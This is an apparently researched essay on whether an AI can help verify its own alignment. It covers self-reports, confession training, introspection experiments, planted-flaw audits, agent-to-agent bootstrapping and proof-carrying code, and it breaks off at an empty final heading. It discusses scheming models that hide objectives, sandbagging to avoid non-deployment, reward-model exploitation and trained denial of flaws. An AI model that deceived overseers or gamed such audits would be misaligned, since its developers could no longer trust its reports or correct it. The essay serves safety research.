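# Using an AI system to help verify its own friendliness

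## What is being proposed, and where did the idea come from?

Using an AI system to help verify its own friendliness is an idea from AI safety research. The people who build an AI would ask it to help them find out whether it has the values they meant to give it. A friendly AI is one whose values lead it to act as its makers, on reflection, would want. The term is older than "aligned AI", which now means much the same. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length treatment, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term for systems that can make real-world plans and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He left open what sort of internal design would achieve this.

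A value deviation is a difference between the values an AI has and the values its makers meant it to have. Suppose a company rewards a chatbot for answers that human raters like, hoping to get a model that cares about giving true and useful answers. It may instead get a model that cares about approval. The two models would answer most questions the same way and differ only where the truth is unwelcome. The company may not think to test such a case, or may not know the true answer itself. Nobody can safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Developers therefore use substitutes, such as honesty tests and probes of the model's internal activity, and then have to judge how much they can infer about the system's values from a good result.

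The AI may be better placed than its makers to find where its aims deviate from what they intended. Copies of it can read its past work far faster than people can, and can write and run tests day and night. If it represents its own aims in some usable form, it may be able to report on them, though how well current models can do this is disputed. And if it is a better researcher than its makers, it may notice faults in its design that they would miss. The standing objection to the idea is that the same advantages would help the AI hide a deviation.

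### Four things to ask for

The most modest request is for a self-report, a model's account of its own behaviour, aims or internal states. A developer might ask, "Did you do anything in this week's work that you think we would object to, and do you have any aim that we would want to change?" and get a few sentences in reply.

A developer could instead ask the AI to write an interpretability tool, which uses a model's internal activity to work out what the model represents or computes. For example, the tool might take a record of a model's activity while it answers questions and flag the answers that the model internally represented as false. The developer could then test the tool on other models with known faults before relying on it to check the AI that wrote it.

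A still more ambitious proposal is a verifiable design: a program, or a design for a whole new AI, delivered with evidence such as a formal proof that people can check without trusting its author. In *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, Barstad (2022) gives an example in which the user asks the system for the best source code it can devise for an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's). The code should be written so that it is "as easy as possible to verify that it works as it should". Somebody also has to supply a specification, an exact statement of the property the proof or test should establish, and "aligned" is not yet precise enough to serve as one.

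In the most ambitious version, the developer asks the AI to carry out a research programme: "Find a way to train the next model so that it does not deceive its users, run the experiments, and write up the evidence that it worked." This is automated alignment research, in which AI agents do much of the work of making AI systems safe. It may produce more experiments and arguments than any human team could repeat.

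I have ordered these by ambition, not by how hard they are to check. A self-report is about the least one can ask for, but there may be nothing to check it against. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, whoever wrote it, even though the proof can be very hard to find.

### Who is answering?

How useful this help is depends on what kind of AI provides it, which by assumption the makers do not know. It is useful to distinguish three kinds.

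One is an AI with unwitting misalignment. Its values deviate in a way it does not know of or does not try to hide, and it would accept correction if somebody pointed the deviation out. It looks for faults in good faith when asked, but it may still fail, because whatever distorted its values may also have distorted its idea of what counts as a fault. Yudkowsky wanted to build AI systems that would welcome correction, and *Creating Friendly AI*, Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the 2001 work, explains how. An AI that treats its present goals as correct by definition has a reason to resist any change to them, because the change conflicts with those goals. But if it treats them as hypotheses about what friendliness is, a correction from its programmers is evidence about something it wants to get right.

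The help could also come from an AI that is indifferent to people. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagines a self-improving system called Hal that is probably "ambivalent to the human condition" and asks it for a version of itself that people could certify as friendly. Such an AI has no stake in either deceiving people or being honest, so one should expect a fake if it would satisfy the request with less effort than the real thing. An indifferent AI could also be dangerous, and Christiano thought that Hal would be likely to destroy everything in the process if simply told to make a friendly AI.

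The worst AI to rely on for this help is a scheming one, which covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues use the word in this sense, and they note that isolated misbehaviour need not be scheming. A model that games a badly written coding test, for example, is not a schemer for that reason alone. A scheming AI wants its makers to conclude that it is safe, or at least not to discover its objective. It can still be helpful where the truth does it no harm. Christiano considered an extreme case in another post of December 2010, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, where the help comes from a genie far cleverer than all human scientists combined and bent on destroying civilisation.

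Barstad thinks developers could not tell from a very capable AI's help which of the three suppliers they have, because the source code it handed over would look just as helpful whether it was aligned or only pretending to be. A reader objected that people might be so far from solving alignment that nothing would look helpful, or that only something completely wrong would. Barstad replied that developers would keep adjusting a system whose answers looked poor, so training selects for answers that look good to them. He allowed that an AI might also pretend to be less capable than it is. His reply seems right to me, but it isn't reassuring, because training would select for looking good in all three suppliers alike.

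Much of the disagreement over asking an AI for help seems to me to be about what kind of AI would be helping. Someone picturing a willing but mistaken assistant and someone picturing Christiano's genie can both be right about the case they have in mind.

### From an essay to a company strategy

The Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. In the section "Layered Mistake Detection", Yudkowsky describes an AI that checks a plan while inventing it and again when it is complete. A separate test asks whether the action could have large, irreversible effects and so deserves a longer look ahead. For example, an AI that knows about gravity and pedestrians could still hurt someone by dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window if it gives the decision no more thought than opening a bottle of Coke.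 This is slightly different from verifying the AI's friendliness, because the checks compare a plan with the goals the AI already has, and a plan that serves the wrong goals well would pass them all.

The closer precedent appears some thirty pages later, under the heading "Cooperative Safeguards". Yudkowsky considered a scenario in which a young AI makes an innocent error that wrecks its own goals, neither it nor the programmers notice, and by the time it could notice, it is clever enough to conceal the damage. One of his remedies was to enlist the AI beforehand in helping its programmers correct it. The programmers watch the AI, infer its goals, compare them with their own better understanding of friendliness, and make a correction. An AI that wants to be friendly, and that thinks its programmers currently understand friendliness better than it does, has good reason to keep this process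 working. From this he derived a rule that the AI should never try to hide its actions or its thinking from the programmers.

Yudkowsky then gave the AI a probabilistic reason to constrain itself. The present AI imagines a future version of itself, knowing only that this version believes concealment is justified. Either the future AI's values have failed, or the programmers have gone wrong and concealment really is the friendly choice. Yudkowsky judged the first case both likelier and more disastrous, even if the future AI's reasoning would look identical from the inside in both cases. The present AI should therefore want safeguards its future self cannot defeat, including ones that would also block the rare justified concealment, and should help design them.

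Yudkowsky thought that a friendly AI would routinely recommend safeguards for another new, untested AI, and that it should reach the same conclusion about itself after reading its own source code. His argument depends on an explicit goal system he designed, which today's trained neural networks do not have. He also recognized that an AI whose friendliness has already failed probably won't care about a rule against concealment, and that one friendly enough to obey the rule may not need it. The safeguards are for the time in between, when a still-friendly AI can help its makers prepare for a future version of itself that will no longer cooperate.

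Seven years later, in *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) announced a scheme on the SL4 mailing list for checking the most powerful AI's trustworthiness. At each step, the AI itself and a chain of gradually lesser intelligences, reaching down to people, would carry out the checks. The AI would work out where a moral system would lead, and people would judge whether they accepted the result, because Armstrong considered people hopeless at the first task but fairly good at the second. In the abstract of a talk on the approach, he claimed to have reduced the hard problem of friendliness to "the somewhat easier problem of trust". He claimed that the outcome would be very good and leave people alive, but not that it would be the best possible.

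This kind of relay is generally called bootstrapping. People check an AI, then use it to help check or align the next, more capable one. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, an entry on a site of explanatory essays, outlines the reasoning. A weak agent that thinks for a long time can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one slightly smarter still, and so on up to the limits of the technology. In the entry's example, a person, Hugh, rates the actions that an AI, Arthur, proposes. While rating an action, Hugh may consult another instance of Arthur, whose advice he also oversees with Arthur's help. Hugh only needs to rate a sample of actions, because a model trained on his ratings can predict the rest. As Arthur learns, he and Hugh together become a more intelligent overseer for Arthur's later training.

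Christiano's two 2010 posts belong to a more suspicious line of thought, which relies entirely on checking what the AI produces instead of trusting the AI. Barstad continued it in a 2022 series, hoping that each program people verify will help them verify more.

By then OpenAI was also pursuing the idea. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, listed three parts of the company's approach: training models on human feedback, using AI to assist the people who evaluate models, and automating alignment research. His argument for automation was partly economic. The field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and if a system could do the research, money spent on computing power would produce progress. The system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, since machines are faster and many copies can work in parallel. It would also not have to be perfectly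 aligned, as long as it was aligned enough to help align its successors. The plan depends largely on people finding it easier to recognise a good alignment proposal than to think of one.

In 2023 OpenAI made this the task of a new Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, summarizes the plan. The team would build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use it to solve the rest of the problem for superintelligent AI, all within four years. Both leaders left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the team less than a year after forming it. Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where his group worked on how to align an automated alignment researcher.

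Others continued to pursue the strategy after the team ended. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute described it as a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, in a paper warning about it. Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing experiments with the strategy. That same year, it had AI agents do research on the final stages of a model's training to reduce faults such as deception and flattery. When it introduced the work, Anthropic said it expected that frontier laboratories may eventually let such agents automate alignment research.

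### Agent N and agent N+1

Bowkis and colleagues describe the structure these plans share. They treat AI development as a series of agents, numbered by generation, each more capable than the last. Many copies of agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys agent N+1, which then joins in assessing agent N+2.

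The assessment must show that the risk is low, and it must be calibrated, which means that among many agents given a 99 per cent chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 are safe. An assessment can show low risk without being calibrated if its authors have overlooked something. If agent N+1 is going to do alignment research, the assessment must also estimate the chance that people will be able to evaluate that research well enough to reach a calibrated verdict on agent N+2. If they can't, the chain breaks even if agent N+1 is honest.

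The division of labour changes over time. Early on, agents write code, run experiments and search for bad behaviour, while people choose the targets, put the evidence together and decide whether it is sufficient. Later, the agents propose research directions and increasingly assemble the assessments, while people act more like a funding body reading the results of a grant. Proponents hope that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, its predecessor will be able to do the extra research needed to align it.

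Formally this is an argument by induction, with probabilities in place of certainties. The chance that every agent up to number n is free of scheming is

P(agent 0) × P(agent 1, given agent 0) × … × P(agent n, given all the earlier ones),

where each factor is the chance that the agent in question is not scheming, given that none of its predecessors was. With a perfectly safe agent 0 and ten further links at 99 per cent each, the product is about 90 per cent; at 95 per cent each it is about 60. These figures are only arithmetic, but they give an idea of how good the links have to be. The condition inside each factor matters as well. Once one agent is scheming, the evidence about the next comes partly from a saboteur, and the later estimates no longer mean what they appear to mean.

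Each agent in this chain vouches for the next, so none has to vouch for itself. People have reason to believe agent N about agent N+1 because agent N−1 helped to verify agent N. Agent 0 has no predecessor, so people have to use their own tests, and whatever help they dare to accept from agent 0, to establish that it is not scheming.

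## What can an AI's own account of its values show?

The people checking agent 0, the first in the chain, could begin by asking it whether its values are the ones they intended. A friendly AI would truthfully say yes, but a scheming AI would also say yes, because confessing would end its plans. They therefore can't tell from the answer alone which one they have built. The circularity objection to self-reports is that they could rely on the answer only if they already trusted the AI, and whether to trust it is what they were trying to find out.

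Bayes' rule shows how far the objection reaches. Written with odds, it is

odds of misalignment after the answer = odds before × P(this answer, if misaligned) ÷ P(this answer, if aligned).

Suppose the makers start with a 20 per cent probability that their model is friendly. If friendly and unfriendly models are both certain to call themselves friendly, the answer is equally likely from either kind, so the probability stays at 20 per cent. Asking ten times makes no difference if both kinds would give the same answer every time.

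The result changes if misaligned models sometimes report a fault. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models are misaligned without knowing it. When asked, 70 per cent of them report a fault, while 5 per cent of the aligned models mistakenly do so. (These rates are only illustrative.) Then 60 misaligned models and 760 aligned ones report no fault, so a model that reports none has about a 7 per cent chance of being misaligned. A reported fault is also informative, since 140 of the 180 models that report one are misaligned.

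Now let half of the misaligned models be schemers who never admit anything:

| Kind of model | Admit a fault | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 800 aligned | 40 | 760 |
| 100 unwittingly misaligned | 70 | 30 |
| 100 scheming | 0 | 100 |

Of the 890 silent models, 130 (about 15 per cent) are misaligned. The makers have learned something, but much less than before, and schemers now make up 77 per cent of the remaining misaligned models. The chance that a model is a schemer rises from 10 per cent overall to just over 11 per cent among the silent ones. If the makers repair or discard every model that confesses, they remove most of the honest misaligned models but leave all the schemers.

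How useful it is to ask a model about its values therefore depends on how often a model with a fault reports it, and on how far that rate falls when the model has a reason to hide it. Researchers can measure the basic rate on models whose faults they already know. The drop is much harder to measure, because nobody has a confirmed schemer to test.

### Why not train it to tell the truth?

Training the AI to be truthful before asking about its values may only move the problem into the training. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog essay, explains why. The trainers show the model many questions with answers that they have marked right or wrong. If every mark is correct, the rules "say what is true" and "say what the questioner believes" fit the marks equally well. If the trainers have marked even one answer wrongly, the second rule fits better.

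The Alignment Research Center, a research group that includes Paul Christiano, calls the two possible results a direct translator and a human simulator. A direct translator puts the AI's own conclusions into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude and reports that. The group considered a dozen or so ways to get the translator and found none entirely satisfactory. In one, a clever operator stages deceptions that fool the other observers, then grades the model's answers by what really happened. This penalises a model that simulates the observers, but not one that simulates the operator. Another proposal penalises complicated models, on the theory that translating a conclusion is simpler than simulating a person. Astral Codex Ten reports that the group doubts this too, because translation could be more complicated if the AI's concepts are very unlike ours.

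This kind of training is poorly suited to questions about the AI's own values. Trainers can grade an answer about broken mirrors, but they don't know the correct answer to "are your values the ones we intended?", and a human simulator would tell them what they already think.

### A system that vouches for itself

The circularity objection has a counterpart in logic. A formal system is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for proving things from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if it is strong enough to do basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. An inconsistent system can, because every statement follows from a contradiction, including the statement that the system is consistent. If such a system proved its own consistency, the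 proof would therefore show that it is inconsistent.

Consistency is very different from friendliness. The theorem also allows a stronger system to prove a weaker one consistent, though somebody then has to trust the stronger one. And it doesn't prevent an AI from proving something about a separate program, which is different from vouching for itself.

Löb's theorem generalises the point. Write □P for "this system can prove P". The theorem is:

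if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only for statements P that it can already prove. A consistent system therefore can't prove this for every P. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose the system proves "if I can prove P, then P is true" for some P, and add "P is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that the original one does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since adding "P is false" causes a contradiction only if the original system proves P. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means that the original system proves P.

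Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to an AI that builds its own successor. They modelled agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, in a repeating pattern like tiles. In the simplest version, an agent acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal, and its successor follows the same rule with the same axioms. The parent can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it would like to reason that the successor will act only on what it has proved, and that whatever it proves is true. Löb's theorem rules out the second step. The parent could give its successor weaker axioms, which it can prove sound, but then each generation reasons from less than the one before, while bootstrapping needs each to reason from more. They called this the Löbian obstacle, and found technical ways around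 it but thought they had only partly solved the underlying problem.

The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would keep their goals from one generation to the next. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. Today's models don't act on proofs either, and the plans for agent N and agent N+1 require only a high probability at each link. The logical result is still a reason not to count a system's endorsement of its own reasoning as separate evidence for that reasoning.

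### What do models know about themselves?

An honest model's account of its values is useful only if the model knows what those values are. Some evidence suggests that models can learn facts about their own behaviour without being told them. In January 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models, which means training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. The examples showed a behaviour without naming it, and the researchers then asked the models to describe themselves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives the example of a model that had learned from samples of insecure code and could state, "The code I write is insecure".

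Nobody had trained these models to report on themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) followed up with the smallest version of a common fine-tuning method and found that this was enough to produce the self-descriptions. The internal representations behind them differed between subjects, which is evidence against a single general faculty of self-knowledge. The models also had no evident reason to hide anything, so Betley's result bears on unwitting misalignment but not on scheming.

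Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, investigated whether a model's reports about its internal states depend on those states. A model might correctly describe itself as a neural network just because it learned this from its training text, so Lindsey set three conditions beyond accuracy. The report must change if the state changes, the model must not infer the state from its own earlier output, and it must register the state as its own before putting it into words. He could test the last condition only indirectly.

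He planted a "thought" in a model and asked about it. For each of 50 random words, he recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about the word. He then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern that stood for the concept. He added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success if the model gave a coherent answer in which it reported a thought and named it correctly before otherwise mentioning the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time when the injection was at its most effective place and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

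Lindsey checked whether the injections just made the model more likely to answer yes by asking it unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not start saying yes to them. So when Opus 4.1 reports an injected thought, that is good evidence of an injection, but a denial is much weaker evidence that there was none. If one trial in five contained an injection, a denial would lower the chance that there was one from 20 per cent to only about 17. The model also did far worse when nobody had explained the set-up. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it gave answers that suggested real detection in 2 of 50 trials.

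Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the question of motives. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer, and in its next answer the model called the word an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before that word, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its account of its intentions depended on its earlier internal state, which is encouraging, but the account was false. A noun planted for one answer is also very different from a value acquired over months of training, and the model had nothing to gain by concealing the noun. Lindsey speculates that better introspection might help a model deceive.

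A more practical test is whether a model can predict what it will do. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this on nine models from six laboratories, running three of them both with and without extra reasoning. It used nine sets of behavioural tests, covering topics such as flattery, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. In the flattery test, for example, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each academic subject when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict those rates. The score was the correlation between the predictions and the measured results, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

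When the models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, they scored 0.04. The score rose to 0.24 when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the exact test questions. But their predictions about "capable AI agents in general", made with the same test questions, scored 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.35. Using the other models' average measured behaviour as the prediction, without asking the model under test anything, scored 0.53. On some tests the models behave so alike that there are few individual differences to predict. But self-prediction was no better on the tests of agents following company policy, where the models differ a great deal. The newest and largest models in the study were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at predicting how they themselves differ.

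The only reliable effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. For harmful behaviours, the models' predictions for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for a generic agent.

This seems to conflict with earlier work by Binder and colleagues. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarises that work as finding that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can, even when the other models have trained on records of that behaviour. The results may differ partly because Binder's team trained models to predict themselves, while Blandfort and Pawar mostly did not. When Blandfort and Pawar did, the model got better at predicting the behaviour in question, but the training also changed that behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before training.

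If Blandfort and Pawar are right, the circularity objection applies even when the model isn't scheming or lying. A model that bases its answers on a general theory of how AI assistants behave will give much the same answer whether or not it has a fault of its own. That answer is then almost equally probable with or without the fault, so by Bayes' rule it is weak evidence either way.

### Teaching models to confess

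A model can identify what it has just done more easily than it can forecast what it will do. If it has just cheated on a task, its work is in front of it, and the difficulty is more in getting it to report the cheating. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to do this. After its main answer, the model writes a confession that lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained on confessions for a quarter of the training process and on ordinary tasks for the rest.

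*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small calculation to argue that the model would not learn to fool the second scorer as well. Suppose that on a hard programming task an honest solution has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling them. The model then gets more reward on average by cheating. A false confession might also fool its scorer half the time. But a model that has cheated can point to exactly where it did so, which the scorer can easily check. As long as the scorer accepts a true confession more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing truthfully.

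OpenAI tested the idea with a scorer that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, and it learned to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whatever its real length. The scorer became worse at catching failures in the main answers, but the confessions, which the same weak scorer graded, became more accurate until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

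Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour in a version of GPT-5 Thinking, OpenAI puts the chance of a false negative, where the model breaks an instruction and then doesn't confess, at 4.4 per cent. That is a share of all cases, so the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed must be higher, unless the model misbehaved every time. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, for instance, it hid or missed about 9 per cent of its misbehaviour.

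The training carried over from ordinary tasks to several unfamiliar kinds of test, including some meant to elicit scheming. Almost all of the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. So confessions work better for what the model did knowingly than for faults it doesn't know about. The 70 per cent in the worked example may be too optimistic for an unwitting deviation.

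It is harder to tell whether the model had any reason to hide its faults. OpenAI had deliberately removed any reason that came from reward, but a scheming AI wants something besides the reward for confessing, and a full confession would stop it from getting that. In one test that comes near this case, the model learns that it will not be deployed if it scores above 50 per cent, so it has a motive to get answers wrong on purpose. On this test, honesty appeared to get worse with training. Barak and colleagues looked at the failures by hand and found mostly borderline cases, in which the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid the threshold. Calling these cases borderline is fair if the aim is to record which instructions a model broke, but for somebody trying to verify its values, the motive matters most. Barak and colleagues also concede that a model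 might answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out whatever nobody thought to ask.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave the model an explicit secret to keep. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. The model gave a false answer in half of these, and in all of them it then correctly told the user whether its answer had been true. None of the exchanges concerned secrets or goals. They then gave the model longer jobs, such as tutoring a student or booking flights. They also gave it a hidden objective, such as getting the student's email address, told it to keep that objective confidential, and finally questioned it.

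The original model always denied having a hidden objective, while the fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it. Their F1 scores were 0 and 0.98. (F1 combines the share of real cases that a test detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) The fine-tuned model also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task. This is the clearest example so far of honesty on easy cases carrying over to harder ones.

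It carried over only under certain conditions. The model had to learn to make the mistakes itself; the effect mostly vanished when Li and her colleagues trained it only to admit errors that somebody else had written into the conversation. The effect also mostly vanished on questions so hard that the model believed its own wrong answers, if the training made it call those answers false. Much of the effect came back when the training matched what the model believed. This suggests that the model had learned to report its beliefs, as one would hope.

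The secret was easy to report, though, because it was in the model's instructions and the model only had to read it back. Confessing also meant disobeying those instructions, and the fine-tuning had made the model somewhat less obedient in general. When a developer's instruction conflicted with a user's, it followed the developer 61 per cent of the time, down from 72. In a variant, the unmodified GPT-4.1 did the job and the fine-tuned model answered questions about it afterwards. The fine-tuned model was nearly as good at detecting the objective, although it had never pursued it. Li and colleagues warn that goals acquired in training might behave quite differently, and that a model can't confess to a goal it can't put into words. The fine-tuning made the model more willing to talk about the hidden objective but didn't stop the model from carrying it out.

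### Models with a trained habit of denial

Several groups have since worked on models whose faults lie in their weights. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) start from one model and make several hundred copies, each with a known planted behaviour. They then train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any copy, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. The adapter should also make a new copy with an unknown fault describe that fault. This method lies somewhere between asking a model about itself and using an interpretability tool, because the model still produces the description but investigators have added weights that change how it does so.

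The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have flaws, such as secretly favouring one country's interests, and to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter could make ten guesses about each model, and at least one was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best method. Because these models resisted disclosure, the result is stronger evidence than Betley's. But they denied their flaws out of trained habit, whereas a schemer would work out what its questioner knew and adjust its answers accordingly.

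Another test model was trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers. Its self-reports included 16 of its 52 known bad habits with the adapter and 2 without it. They never included the hidden objective behind all 52, which was to please the scoring system, though an investigator might infer it from the 16 reported habits.

The adapter also produces false reports. On two models that underperformed on purpose, 33 per cent of its reports mentioned deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8 per cent of its reports on similar models that had not underperformed deliberately. By Bayes' rule, one such report raises the probability that a model is underperforming on purpose from 20 per cent to about 34 per cent. False reports were most common when Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to the original model from which they had made the copies. This is a problem for a developer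 who wants to check a new model's values, because the developer needs to know about the whole model and not only what the last fine-tuning changed.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried one of the adapters on seven fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, and its rate of correct reports ranged from zero to 100 per cent. Where that rate was zero, over 95 per cent of its answers described behaviours that the model did not have. All of the hidden behaviours appeared only under some condition, such as a rare word or a particular topic, and earlier work had shown that models describe themselves poorly when a behaviour has a narrow trigger.

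Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own training data. They compare the model's internal activity on that data with its activity on neutral text, and treat the difference as a marker of what the model has learned. The adapter then keeps this marker active while the model answers questions about itself. This method detected all seven behaviours and produced about half as many false reports. It could also describe broad misbehaviour beyond anything obvious in the data. But the method needs the training data, and a developer worried about values that emerged from the whole of training can't point to a few hundred examples that caused them.

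A third approach trains honesty into an add-on that stays off during ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) uses an "honest persona" that reviews the model's output once the model has finished. Because the persona is off while the model works, training it can't change how the model behaves, whereas OpenAI's method and Li's train the same weights the model uses for its work. According to Kutsyk and Zieliński, the persona caught 96 per cent of cases in a standard auditing exercise, again on a model with a planted flaw.

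Experiments with planted flaws don't show whether these methods work on faults that nobody intended. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and published online. They measured how much more or less willing each model was than its parent to comply with harmful requests in 13 categories, and trained adapters to make the models describe the change. The adapters also worked on models and categories not used in training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to how unwitting misalignment would really arise. However, the models reported a change in how readily they comply with harmful requests, which ordinary tests can measure and which is weak evidence of a model's aims. Yoshida and colleagues also traced the verdict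 of "safer" or "riskier" mainly to the parent model's original weights, which leaves some doubt about how much the verdict reflects the particular model's history.

### Does the honesty last?

A model that reports its failures well may stop doing so after its next round of training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used a puzzle in which the model must combine four given numbers to reach a target, and a computer can check the result exactly. They began with a small model that already tended to admit failure and trained it further, rewarding only correct solutions. Then they repeated the same training 20 times.

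All 20 models ended up about equally good at the puzzle, solving between 34 and 49 per cent, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. Training made the models' honesty unpredictable but did not reduce it on the whole, since ten admitted a larger share of their failures than the starting model and ten a smaller share. In one test the researchers varied only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only tiny rounding errors, and the rate of admission ranged from 19 to 85 per cent.

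These models had no reason to hide a failure, because the reward ignored what they said about it. Feng and colleagues think this is why the models' honesty was unstable. They found the same instability in the use of a polite phrase that the training examples included for no particular reason, and it almost disappeared once a clear rule governed when to use the phrase. This supports rewarding honest reports directly, as OpenAI did. Most of the models in the study were tiny by 2026 standards. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, also varied widely in its honesty over eight runs, though its skill at the puzzle varied more too.

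The 70 per cent admission rate in the worked example could therefore differ from one model to the next. If the rate were 90 per cent, silence would lower a 20 per cent suspicion of misalignment to about 2.5 per cent. If it were 26 per cent, silence would lower that suspicion only to about 16 per cent. A developer who measured the rate on one model and assumed it for the next, trained by the same recipe, could be off by that much even if the model did not deceive anyone.

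Feng's team partly remedied this by adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model's behaviour. The penalty applied only to failed attempts in the proper format, and with it the runs became much more alike in how often they admitted failure. The smallest models lost some of their skill at the puzzle, while slightly larger ones got a little better.

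## Can a distrusted AI be made to hand over a design or proof that people can check?

A model's account of its own values is weak evidence if the model might be lying. A program that comes with a proof of its safety avoids this problem, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on its author's honesty. The developer would still have to trust the checker, a simple program that tests whether every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

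### Proof-carrying code

Computer scientists worked out this arrangement for ordinary software in the 1990s. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, considered an operating system that has to run a stranger's program inside its own core, where a bad program could do great damage. In their solution, the operating system publishes a safety policy and accepts only proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they obey the policy.

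In *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997), the recipient of a program goes through it instruction by instruction and derives a logical formula. If the formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The supplier derives the same formula, proves it and sends the proof with the program. The recipient checks that this is a valid proof of the formula the recipient derived, so a supplier can't pass off a harmful program with a sound proof about a harmless one. If somebody tampers with the program in transit, the proof will usually fail, and if it still passes, the altered program is safe too.

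Necula preferred a checkable proof to a digital signature because a signature shows only who wrote the program, and even trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act maliciously. The supplier also does the hard work of finding the proof, while a basic checker takes only a couple of pages of code.

One of Necula's examples is a short program that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the program reads only memory it is allowed to read and that, if it finishes, it leaves a whole number in the right place. It doesn't show that this number is the sum of the list, or that the program ever finishes. A program that always returned zero would also pass, because Necula's policy covered only the safe use of memory.

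Proofs become much harder to find as programs grow. For every loop, for example, somebody has to state a fact that stays true each time the loop repeats. Necula doubted that this method would work for programs of realistic size, and had more hope for compilers that would produce the proof while translating the program. A very capable AI might find proofs that neither people nor compilers could, which is one reason to ask it for them.

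### A successor with a certificate

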